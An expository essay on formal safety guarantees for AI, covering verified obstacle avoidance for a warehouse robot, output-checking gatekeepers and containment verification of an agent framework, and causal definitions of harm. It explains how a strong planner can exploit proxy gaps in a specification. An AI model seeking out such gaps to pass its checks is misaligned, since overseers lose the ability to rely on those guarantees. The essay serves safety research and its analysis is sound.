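# Human concepts in formal safety specifications for AI

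## What a formal safety guarantee says

Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a system behaves according to a written specification. Engineers have applied it to aircraft controllers, processors, operating-system kernels and robots. A proof covers every case that the mathematical model of the system allows, usually infinitely many, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried.

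For most of its history, formal verification was too slow for ordinary use, because a proof about one real program could take experts years. That is changing fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Some AI researchers want proofs of this kind about the behaviour of AI systems themselves. An example much simpler than an AI helps show what such a proof would establish.

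### A robot in a warehouse

Take a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse where people also work. It should never collide with anything. Before anyone can prove that it won't, an engineer has to replace the warehouse with a list of quantities:

- p, the robot's position on the floor
- v, its speed, zero or more
- a, its acceleration, anywhere between −b (full braking) and A (full power)
- q, the position of the nearest point of some obstacle
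- w, the obstacle's velocity

These are the state variables. A *state* gives a value to each of them, so it describes the parts of the warehouse included in the model at one instant. The model leaves out the colour of the boxes and the difference between a person and a pillar. Philosophers and computer scientists call the set of things and variables in a model its *ontology*. A *trace* is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that describes one complete course of events.

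A *predicate* is a function that returns true or false for a state, or for a whole course of events. Here collision(s) is true if the distance between p and q in state s is zero. The safety rule can be written as □¬collision ("always not collision") in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A trace satisfies the rule if collision is false in every state of the trace, and the robot satisfies it if every trace that the model allows does. Any breach of a "never" rule happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The box eventually arrives" is different because no finite delay violates it. Rules of this second kind are also useful, because a robot that never leaves its charging bay satisfies □¬collision without delivering the box.

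Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a rule of this form for a broad class of wheeled robots. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. In their simplest model the obstacles stand still. The controller may brake whenever it likes, but it may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

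v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v)

where T is the longest possible time between two control decisions. The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its present speed. The second is the ground it covers if it accelerates for the whole of T, plus the extra braking distance for the speed it gains by doing so. For a robot that moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides ten times a second, this comes to about 1.3 metres.

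The proof works by induction. The condition "the distance is greater than v²/2b" holds at the start, when the robot is standing still and clear of the obstacle. No step that the controller permits can make the condition false, so it always holds. Since v²/2b is never negative, the distance never reaches zero. The proof leaves A, b and T as symbols, so the theorem covers every robot that fits the equations, however strong its brakes are.

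### Allowing more than can happen

Nobody can write down equations for how a warehouse worker moves, so the model by Mitsch and colleagues lets a moving obstacle take any velocity in any direction at every step, as long as its speed stays at or below some limit V. A person would make hardly any of these motions, but the argument still holds. If the model includes every real trace, and every trace of the model satisfies the rule, then every real trace satisfies it too. A model that allows at least everything that can really happen is called a *sound over-approximation*. An engineer who uses one does not need a theory of what the worker wants or where she is going.

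The robot has to be more cautious if it allows for somebody walking straight at it the whole time it is braking. With V at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the distance in the example grows from 1.3 metres to about 3. If V is set high enough, the robot can barely use a narrow aisle.

The safety rule itself also has to change when people can move, because no controller can stop somebody from walking into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore count the robot as safe if no collision can happen "where the robot is to blame". They formalize this by requiring the distance to be greater than zero whenever the robot's speed v is not zero, so a collision with a stationary robot doesn't count. They point out that a robot could satisfy this rule and still stop where an oncoming vehicle has no chance of avoiding it, so they also proved a stricter version that leaves the other party room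 to brake. Mathematics cannot settle which version is right, because they express different opinions about who is responsible for avoiding a collision, and somebody has to choose between them before proving that a robot is safe.

The over-approximation can also be false. If the limit V is 1.5 metres per second and a forklift comes round the corner at 4, the real trace falls outside the model and the theorem does not apply to it. Mitsch and colleagues write that collisions never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". Proofs about software have similar conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover particular entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system.

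Some failures, such as a brake giving way, are impossible to rule out. For these, an engineer replaces "never" with a *probabilistic bound*: the probability that a trace contains a collision is at most ε, where ε might be one in a million per shift.

### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) generalised this scheme to AI systems of any kind, partly because of the weakness of testing. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. They want developers of dangerous systems to offer a quantitative guarantee instead, which has three components.

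The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. The *verifier* proves that the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails. In the warehouse, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the freely moving obstacle, the specification is "no collision while the robot is moving", and the verifier is the theorem prover. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating wherever feasible, and say that society should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation. They grade the options for each component on a scale from crude to ambitious.

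In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The probabilities within each distribution can represent events such as brake failure, for which engineers have failure rates. Nobody has reliable probabilities for how people will behave, so the model can use the set to cover a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

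With M for the world model, φ for the specification and V now standing for the verifier, the guarantee comes to this:

**For every output x: if V(x) = pass, then P(the trace violates φ) ≤ ε for every probability distribution P in M(x).**

M(x) is the set of distributions over traces that the world model yields once the AI has produced the output x. Suppose the robot's planner proposes to drive down aisle four at 2 metres per second and turn left. The verifier takes that plan, works out the worst probability of a collision across everything the model allows, and compares it with ε. If the plan passes, the robot drives. If it doesn't, the robot brakes or a simpler backup controller takes over. (Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee for a whole policy, a rule that fixes the AI's action after every possible history. The formula here is the version for a checker that stands between the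 AI and the world and examines each output before it takes effect.)

Everything in the formula is relative to the world model M, and small chances of error in M add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if M is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second through a ten-hour shift, with δ at one in a million, this lower bound is about 70 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, but a flawless proof on a model that seems excellent at each step can still give fairly weak assurance about a day's work.

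### Why the AI's internals drop out

The formula has terms for an output, a verifier, a world model, a specification and some probabilities, but none for the AI's weights, training, goals or beliefs. Two planners that propose the same path therefore get the same verdict, even if one is a hundred lines of readable code and the other is a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the approach "remains agnostic" about how developers produced the core system, and that the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

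This is a large part of the attraction. Most other ways of making an AI safe depend on some fact about its insides, for example that training gave it the intended goals, or that the reasoning it writes down is the reasoning that drives its behaviour. Such facts are hard to check. Here nobody needs them, at least if the verifier examines outputs one by one. (A proof in advance about everything a neural network will ever do is another matter, and may well require a look inside.)

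*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies PocketFlow, a small software framework through which a language model takes actions such as calling tools. The proof assumes nothing about the AI's abilities or intentions. It represents the AI as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action of the type the framework accepts. The theorem states that, for every possible sequence of such actions, each external effect the framework emits obeys a fixed policy.

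The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, every effect on the outside world must go through the interface in the model, so the theorem does not cover bugs in the underlying operating system. Second, the policy may refer only to actions, recorded events and the state of the software, as in "Send nothing to an address outside this list." Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and non-deception. Sending a message to a permitted address counts as the same action whether the message is honest or misleading, so a policy limited to these terms cannot distinguish between the two.

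### Somebody's concepts

The predicates so far have been easy to specify: two positions coincide, a program crashes, or a message goes to a given address. Once the variables are fixed, the meaning of such a predicate is clear, and a machine can evaluate it without understanding why it matters to people. But the first example of a safety specification that Dalrymple and colleagues give is that the AI should never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. For the formula to apply, φ must contain a predicate that is true of exactly the traces in which somebody is harmed, and the world model needs variables fine enough to express it. A person might write that predicate by hand. If that proves too hard, the obvious alternative is to get it from a machine that has learned what harm is.

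At that point the guarantee may depend on a *shared-concepts assumption*, namely that some machine it relies on divides up the world as people do, at least for the concept in question. This assumption could easily be false. For example, a network might learn to predict very accurately how everything in the warehouse moves, and its most useful categories might be "drifts", "rolls" and "stays put until pushed". Forklifts and walking people share one category, while a worker kneeling to tie a shoelace is in another with the crates. No category corresponds to "person". If an engineer uses the closest match as the predicate in the rule "never pass within a metre of a person", the verifier will work correctly and the proof will be valid, but the rule won't protect the kneeling worker.

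The damage in that example came from the network that supplied a term in the specification, and an error in the world model could cause the same kind of damage. The planner, which is the *governed AI* (the system whose outputs the verifier checks), was not at fault. The formula would still hold however strange the planner's concepts were.

Making proofs easier to produce will not remove this difficulty, and makes it more noticeable. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds the main programme in this field. The programme's director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that it had moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof, and that it would begin with cybersecurity, where specifications are comparatively tractable. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the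 assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. The proof does not use the governed AI's concepts, but the specification has to use somebody's, and it is unclear whose if people cannot write all of it themselves.

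## Where human concepts enter the guarantee

The proof about the warehouse robot used very few human concepts. Its terms were positions, speeds and distances, and it represented a person as one more obstacle. Suppose the owner now wants the robot to keep further away from people than from pillars, and never to injure anyone. The engineer then needs the concepts of a person and an injury, which might enter in six places: the variables of the world model, the predicates of the specification, the sensors and labels that connect both to the real building, the model of how people behave, the acceptable level of risk, and the AI tools that help her write or check all of this.

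The governed AI usually doesn't need these concepts, since the verifier checks only its outputs. The exception is a rule about the governed AI's own mind. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. Such a guarantee would rely on the governed AI's own concept of harm. In all other cases, the question is whether some other machine needs the concept or only the people who write the specification do.

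### The entry points

A specification can only refer to what the world model describes. A rule that uses only the variables p, v, q and w cannot express "the robot never injures a person". An engineer can add variables for each worker's position and for the force of an impact. She needs the concept of a worker to do this, but no machine needs it. If a network learns the variables from video instead, its training determines what a rule can refer to. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest variables that nobody can observe, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. Since these humans are hypothetical, a machine would probably have to predict their judgement.

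The engineer might write the predicate by hand and define an injury as any blow to a worker of more than, say, 150 newtons. Then no machine has to learn the concept of injury. If she instead trains a network on examples of injuries, the guarantee depends on what the network learned from them.

Even with a handwritten predicate, the robot needs sensors to check whether the predicate holds in the building. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface, which is enough for a rule against hitting anything. If the rule is stricter for people than for pillars, the robot also has to tell them apart, usually with a camera and a classifier trained on pictures that annotators have labelled "person" or "not person". The guarantee then depends on whether the classifier has learned the annotators' concept of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes formalise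 safety for a whole vehicle even when nobody can formalise what it means for its object detector to be correct. The original collision rule was of this kind. It protects people without having to identify them, but it requires the robot to be as careful around crates as around workers.

Models of human behaviour are harder to build. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build one that is both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They prefer an over-approximation, like the speed limit V for warehouse workers, which the engineer can choose without a machine's help. This works well for people's physical movements but badly for their thoughts and decisions. If a chatbot's world model allows a reader to do anything at all after reading a message, then any message could lead to disaster, and the verifier has to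 reject them all. To prove anything useful, the engineer must rule out some reactions, which requires a theory of how people respond to what they read. If that theory comes from a trained network, the guarantee depends on the network's model of people.

Somebody has to decide which event the acceptable risk ε is the probability of. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each severity, so someone has to decide how severe a crushed foot is compared with a bruise. In her thesis for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann treats this as a question of legitimacy. She wants procedures that let the people affected deliberate about acceptable risks, and bargaining formulas that combine their preferences even when these are only partly known. A machine doesn't have to share people's attitude to risk if they make the decision themselves,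 but it would have to if it filled in their missing preferences.

The last entry point is the use of AI to draft and audit specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and generate cases on which two candidates disagree. Such a tool can have very strange concepts without doing any damage, provided that people read and understand everything it writes before they accept it. The danger is greater if people rely on the tool to find what they missed. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, imagines an assistant that generates counterexamples likely to surprise a human. If the assistant, like the network that had no category for people, groups a kneeling worker with the crates, it may never produce that case, and the auditors could easily conclude that the gap does not exist. Ammann does not want to automate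 world modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or misalignment would then get into the model.

The shared-concepts assumption is needed again wherever a machine fixes the meaning of a term and nobody can check the result. People who write the definitions themselves don't need it, but they may still fail to write down what they meant. For example, an engineer who knows what an injury is may write a rule that covers only blows, forgetting that a robot blocking a fire exit can kill people without touching them. Her colleagues can at least read the rule and check it for such omissions.

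### Two scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column shows who must have the human concept, which their scale does not record.

| Level | Specification | Who must have the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | The judges |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Another machine |
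| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The authors |
| 4 | A formula in logic with neural networks inside it, which link certain human concepts to physical states | Another machine |
| 5 | A formula that AI composes from parts, all of which people audit | The auditors |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express | The authors |
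| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context | Whoever writes it |

The shared-concepts assumption is present at levels 2 and 4 but not at level 3. An engineer who moves from level 3 to level 4 can cover concepts she couldn't define by hand, but she has to trust a network.

At level 4 she writes the outer form of the rule herself, for example □(person(x) → distance(x) > 1 m), or "always, if x is a person, the robot is more than a metre from x". Anyone who knows the notation can read the arrow and the distance, but *person* is a network with perhaps millions of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues call such components "uninterpreted", meaning that nobody has worked out how they produce their outputs. A verifier may be able to prove that the robot stays more than a metre away from everything for which the network returns "true". Concluding that people are safe also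 requires believing that the network returns "true" for every person. That belief is a *bridge principle*, an unproved statement that links what the verifier proved to what people care about.

If the network returns "true" for a coat stand, the robot makes a needless detour, but if it returns "false" for the kneeling worker, she may get hurt. The network's category therefore has to include every person, but it may also include many other things. Dalrymple and colleagues call a predicate "conservative" if it is sufficient for safety without being necessary. The engineer could aim for this by lowering the network's threshold, so that it returns "true" for anything that slightly resembles a person. That helps with borderline cases, but it won't help if the kneeling worker gets the same score as a crate.

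The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps made with machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
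- Level 4: models that somebody has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A higher level makes the predictions more trustworthy, but it doesn't supply human concepts. At level 4, a relation pairs each physical state with one or more states of a simpler model, and the proof shows that the simpler model allows every physically possible transition. A model without the category "person" could meet this requirement, which concerns only how states follow one another. Level 5 suits rules about a program's inputs and outputs, but it can't cover a rule about injuries, because whether an output injures anybody depends on the world outside the program.

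One system can mix these levels. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to use strong models for sensors and machinery and weaker ones for social matters. Harm, consent and deception often depend on social matters, so the world model will tend to be weakest for these concepts.

### Vague words and proxies

Even if a machine copied a human concept perfectly, the concept might not have precise boundaries. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a *vague predicate* because people sometimes disagree about whether a person has come to harm. For example, they might disagree about whether the robot harms a worker if it startles her and she drops her coffee. The formula has to classify every trace, so the specification must draw a line where ordinary usage has none. Theorists' formal definitions of harm, many of them based on causation, have to draw one too. Counting every disputed case as harm would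 be cautious, but the robot might then hardly be able to move. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for two alternatives, which are to write several definitions and require the plan to pass under each, or to assign probabilities to the definitions.

Engineers often replace a difficult concept with a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that normally goes along with it. Suppose each worker has a radio tag on her jacket, and the robot must slow down near a tag. Every route to the loading bay passes a worker. On 999 routes in 1,000 she is wearing her jacket, and on the other she has hung it up somewhere else. Slowing down adds ten seconds, and the routes are otherwise equally fast.

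A planner that picks a route at random will speed past an untagged worker on one trip in 1,000. If it compares ten routes and takes the fastest, this happens on about 1 per cent of trips. With 1,000 routes the figure is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. All these trips satisfy the specification. The rate rises because the planner searches for fast routes, and those are the ones where the proxy fails. The planner has no goal of harming workers and may have no concept of one.

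This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", although the measure in the example wasn't the target. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by seeking a higher score. But the planner still favors faster plans, which is enough to lead it to ones where the tags don't match the people.

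Although the proof ignores the AI's internals, the AI's behaviour still affects whether the bridge principle is true. In this example, the principle is that a robot which slows down near tags also slows down near workers. This holds for nearly all the routes a human dispatcher would pick, but for almost none of those a thorough search would pick. An AI with alien strategies will propose plans that nobody had in mind when choosing the proxy, and years of good experience with ordinary plans are a poor guide to how well the proxy will work for these. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the AI is a strong planner or optimiser.

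### Has the difficulty only moved?

Some critics think that this problem undermines the whole approach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library for testing Python programs. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes four layers, with a substantial gap between each and the next: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. He says of the scheme by Dalrymple and colleagues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but would rather see people spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

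Andrew Dickson made a similar case in August 2024, and Ammann quotes him at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that such proofs will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. When the Perseverance rover went to Mars, for instance, engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing. Dickson accepts that AI will help with the search for proofs, but he thinks many of the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification.

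Ammann replies that the specification only has to define which states are off limits in one setting, not capture human preferences as a whole. Engineers can specify separately what the AI should achieve there. They can also pair a powerful controller with a simple backup and prove that the system always stays in a state from which the backup can recover, instead of proving directly that the controller is safe. In the warehouse, the verifier would check two steps ahead at every decision and switch control to the brakes if it might soon be too late to brake.

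The backup makes the specification easier to write, because "safe" can now mean something as simple as "standing still, clear of the exits". But someone still has to identify the safe states, and the backup only works if such states exist. A robot can reach one by stopping, but stopping a chatbot doesn't undo the effect of a message that someone has already read.

Ammann also argues that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intention and specification, but that here the specification is at least explicit, so different people can audit it. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which trains a language model on written principles, and where it isn't entirely clear how the text translates into behaviour.

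Ammann is right that it helps to move a difficulty from billions of weights to a page that people can read. Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling also needs a list of outcomes to worry about. But Ammann's argument only works where the page contains the meaning of the concepts it uses. At levels 2 and 4, the difficulty has moved from one network to another, and publishing the formula doesn't make *person* any easier to inspect. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than problems that depend on what individual people do. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. That leaves out many of the situations where deception and consent matter most.

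### What Safeguarded AI chose to specify

The history of the Safeguarded AI programme shows which specifications its directors thought were worth attempting first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs. The programme would fund tools, specialised machine learning and applications.

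In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, dropped its machine-learning part. He explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to be developed anyway. He thought the money would do more good in a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet, including those used by power grids and air traffic control.

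The programme then cancelled a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but warns that this is no substitute for work on AI safety, because ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

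The directors gave speed and urgency as their reasons for the change and didn't mention human concepts, but cybersecurity lets them avoid most of those concepts. The May 2026 call for proposals from Ammann's programme limits its claims to "pure cyber", which it defines as operations conducted by "sending bits through wires". This excludes social engineering (tricking people into giving access), misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. According to the call, pure cyber accounts for only an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

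In the thesis, Ammann predicts that trust will concentrate in the specifications, and the call includes measures to address this. It acknowledges that "the specification itself may be incomplete" and requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, independent attackers try to break the results for one, and the last week is for review. By November 2026 the programme was funding eight projects with £22 million.

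One of the call's suggested targets is software that manages a private network built on WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines that the access policy permits, even as devices join, change keys and leave. "Authorised" is a human concept, but no machine has to learn it, because a written policy defines it and the proof assumes that whoever issues identities does so correctly. The theorem would still hold if a stranger persuaded an administrator to enrol the stranger's laptop, because the laptop would count as authorised.

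## Defining harm with causal models

We can define a robot collision by what happened alone, but harm usually also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a patient takes a drug and dies, the visible events may be the same whether the drug or the disease killed her, but the drug harmed her only in the first case. A predicate for harm therefore has to compare what happened with a hypothetical alternative.

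Philosophers disagree about which comparison to make. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote Ben Bradley's verdict that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble". They think much of the trouble comes from philosophers treating causation informally, and that formal causal models can remove it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, came to a similar view but proposed a different definition.

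### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues start with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

A *structural causal model* of this situation has two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous ones. Here these are three independent facts about the patient: whether she is robust enough to recover untreated (probability 0.5), resistant to Treatment 1 (0.4) or allergic to Treatment 2 (0.2). Together they make up the *context*. Each of the other variables has an equation that determines its value. The equation for recovery, Y, depends on the treatment, A:

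- A = 0 (no treatment): she recovers if she is robust.
- A = 1: she recovers if she is robust or not resistant.
- A = 2: she recovers if she is not allergic.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. To find it, one keeps the context as it was, changes A and solves the equations again.

Richens and colleagues measure the harm done by an action a against a *default action* ā:

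**h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))**

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. x stands for background facts such as the patient's medical history, y is the actual outcome, and U is a utility function that scores how good each outcome is for her. P is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. The "max" leaves out cases in which the default would have been worse, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

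If the default is no treatment, and recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 causes no such deaths, because robust patients always survive it. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, of all patients.

A trial could not detect this difference from recovery rates, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment would find that 80 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated ones recover. Those rates are compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 20 per cent. When the equations are unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm. This is cautious, but here the bound is 20 per cent for both treatments.

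A rule about harm in this sense therefore needs a world model that not only assigns probabilities to traces but also determines, for each trace, what the default action would have led to. An engineer could try to avoid this requirement by limiting the probability of death instead, since each trace shows whether the patient dies. This would also limit harm, because everyone whom a treatment harms in this example dies. But a 10 per cent limit would forbid both treatments, and it would also forbid leaving the patient alone.

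Richens and colleagues prove a related theorem about objectives that score an AI only on actions and outcomes. Suppose the AI has a default action and at least two others, and no action is certain to turn out at least as well as another. Then for any such objective, there is an environment in which a top-scoring action is needlessly harmful, meaning another action has at least as high an expected utility and does less expected harm. The proof constructs environments that have identical outcome statistics but differ in which of two actions is more harmful. The objective cannot distinguish these environments, so in at least one of them it gives a top score to a needlessly harmful action.

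### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, d, instead of a default action. It represents how well off the person could expect to be. They add to the causal model an outcome variable O and a utility u for each outcome. They then define what it means for an event X = x, rather than an alternative x′, to cause the outcome o rather than o′:

- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happen.
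- AC2: changing X to x′, while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, would produce o′, which differs from o.
- AC3: X = x has no superfluous parts.

The event harms the person if it also meets two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d, so she ends up below the default.
- H2: for some alternative x′, the event rather than x′ causes o rather than some o′ with a higher utility.

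It *strictly* harms her if H3 also holds, which requires that the alternative x′ would not have turned out worse for her. Formally, u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome x′ would have led to with nothing held fixed.

A sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), defines the amount of harm as max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), using the alternative that makes it largest. The paper applies this definition to the two treatments, with the utility of recovery as the default. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients. The last figure in the first row is not in the paper, but it follows from the same reasoning.

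| Choice | Recover | Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | 0 | 460 |
| Treatment 1 | 800 | 0 | 160 |
| Treatment 2 | 800 | 100 | 200 |

Treatment 1 now harms 160 people, because 160 of the 200 who die under it would have survived with Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 200 people who die of it, including those the disease would have killed anyway. All but 40 of the 500 people who die untreated would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

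Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that medical researchers normally measure a drug's harms against an untreated group, and would call a weaker drug less beneficial rather than harmful. The zero in the first row is an advantage for a safety specification because a default action does no harm compared with itself, so the AI always has at least one permitted option. Engineers can state separately what the AI should achieve. With the other definition and a limit of 10 per cent, the AI has no permitted option, since even taking no action exceeds the limit.

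### Hard cases

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so simply comparing his outcomes with and without Alice's theft implies that she did him no harm. Alice does harm him under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, because AC2 lets us hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, and Bob then keeps his clubs if Alice steals nothing either.

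Richens and colleagues get the same answer from a second version of their formula, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. Here they exclude the path through Eve. The equations don't determine which paths to count, so somebody has to choose. In one of their examples, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The equations are identical, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first example. Richens and colleagues therefore count only the direct path in the first and all paths in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

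Their own definition has trouble with a case that Richens and colleagues devised. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if one holds fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Changing the default utility doesn't help, because any default that clears the officer also clears the sharpshooter who killed the man.

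The broader definition seems better suited to a safety specification, where it is usually better to count too much as harm than too little, but it can also miss harms. If Alice steals Bob's only dollar and a sympathetic colleague gives him another, Bob ends up no worse off than in the obvious default, so H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

*Failing to benefit* someone is easier to handle. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say she harmed him. Both definitions agree that she didn't, provided the default is that Bob gets no clubs. If Alice is instead a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, so withholding them counts as harm.

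The hardest case is what philosophers call the *non-identity problem*, in which a person exists only because of the act that seems to harm them. Suppose a doctor advises a woman to wait two months before conceiving, because she has an infection that would give her child a chronic illness. She doesn't wait, and her daughter Ann has the illness but a life well worth living. If the woman had waited, she would have had a different child.

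To apply the formula by Richens and colleagues with waiting as the default, somebody must assign a utility to Ann's never existing. If that utility is 0 and her actual life has a utility of 0.7, then according to the formula her mother did not harm her. If nobody assigns a utility to her never existing, the formula gives no result.

Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, whether Ann's mother harmed her depends on the variables in the model. Suppose one variable records whether Ann exists. Holding it at "exists" while changing her mother's choice to "waits" gives a healthy Ann with a utility of 1. If the default utility is also 1, her mother harmed her, though not strictly, because Ann would not have existed if her mother had waited. The definition leaves the modeller to decide whether Ann could have been born to a mother who waited. A modeller who thinks she could not will exclude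 the combination of "exists" and "waits", and then there is no harm.

### What people have to supply

Both definitions need a utility function, a default and a choice of variables. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the role of the default with a customer who leaves no tip. They think he harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. The equations and utilities can be the same in both places, so only the default distinguishes the two cases.

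The choice of variables matters in Beckers and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car. The crash injures its driver, Bob, but a collision with the stationary car would have injured him more seriously. The manufacturer's model includes only these two options, and under it the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" as a third option makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues claim only to show where the two sides disagree, not to settle the dispute.

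When an AI's decisions affect many people, someone must also decide how to combine the harms to them. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding the harms up, with a penalty if the average harm to a listed group exceeds the overall average by a set amount. People must choose the groups, the penalty and the amount. In a version completed after Halpern's death in February 2026, they connect their work to a dispute in precision medicine. Dawid and Senn would treat a patient whenever treatment improves the average outcome. Mueller and Pearl would give the probability of harming the patient more weight than the probability of benefiting her, and people would have to choose how much more.

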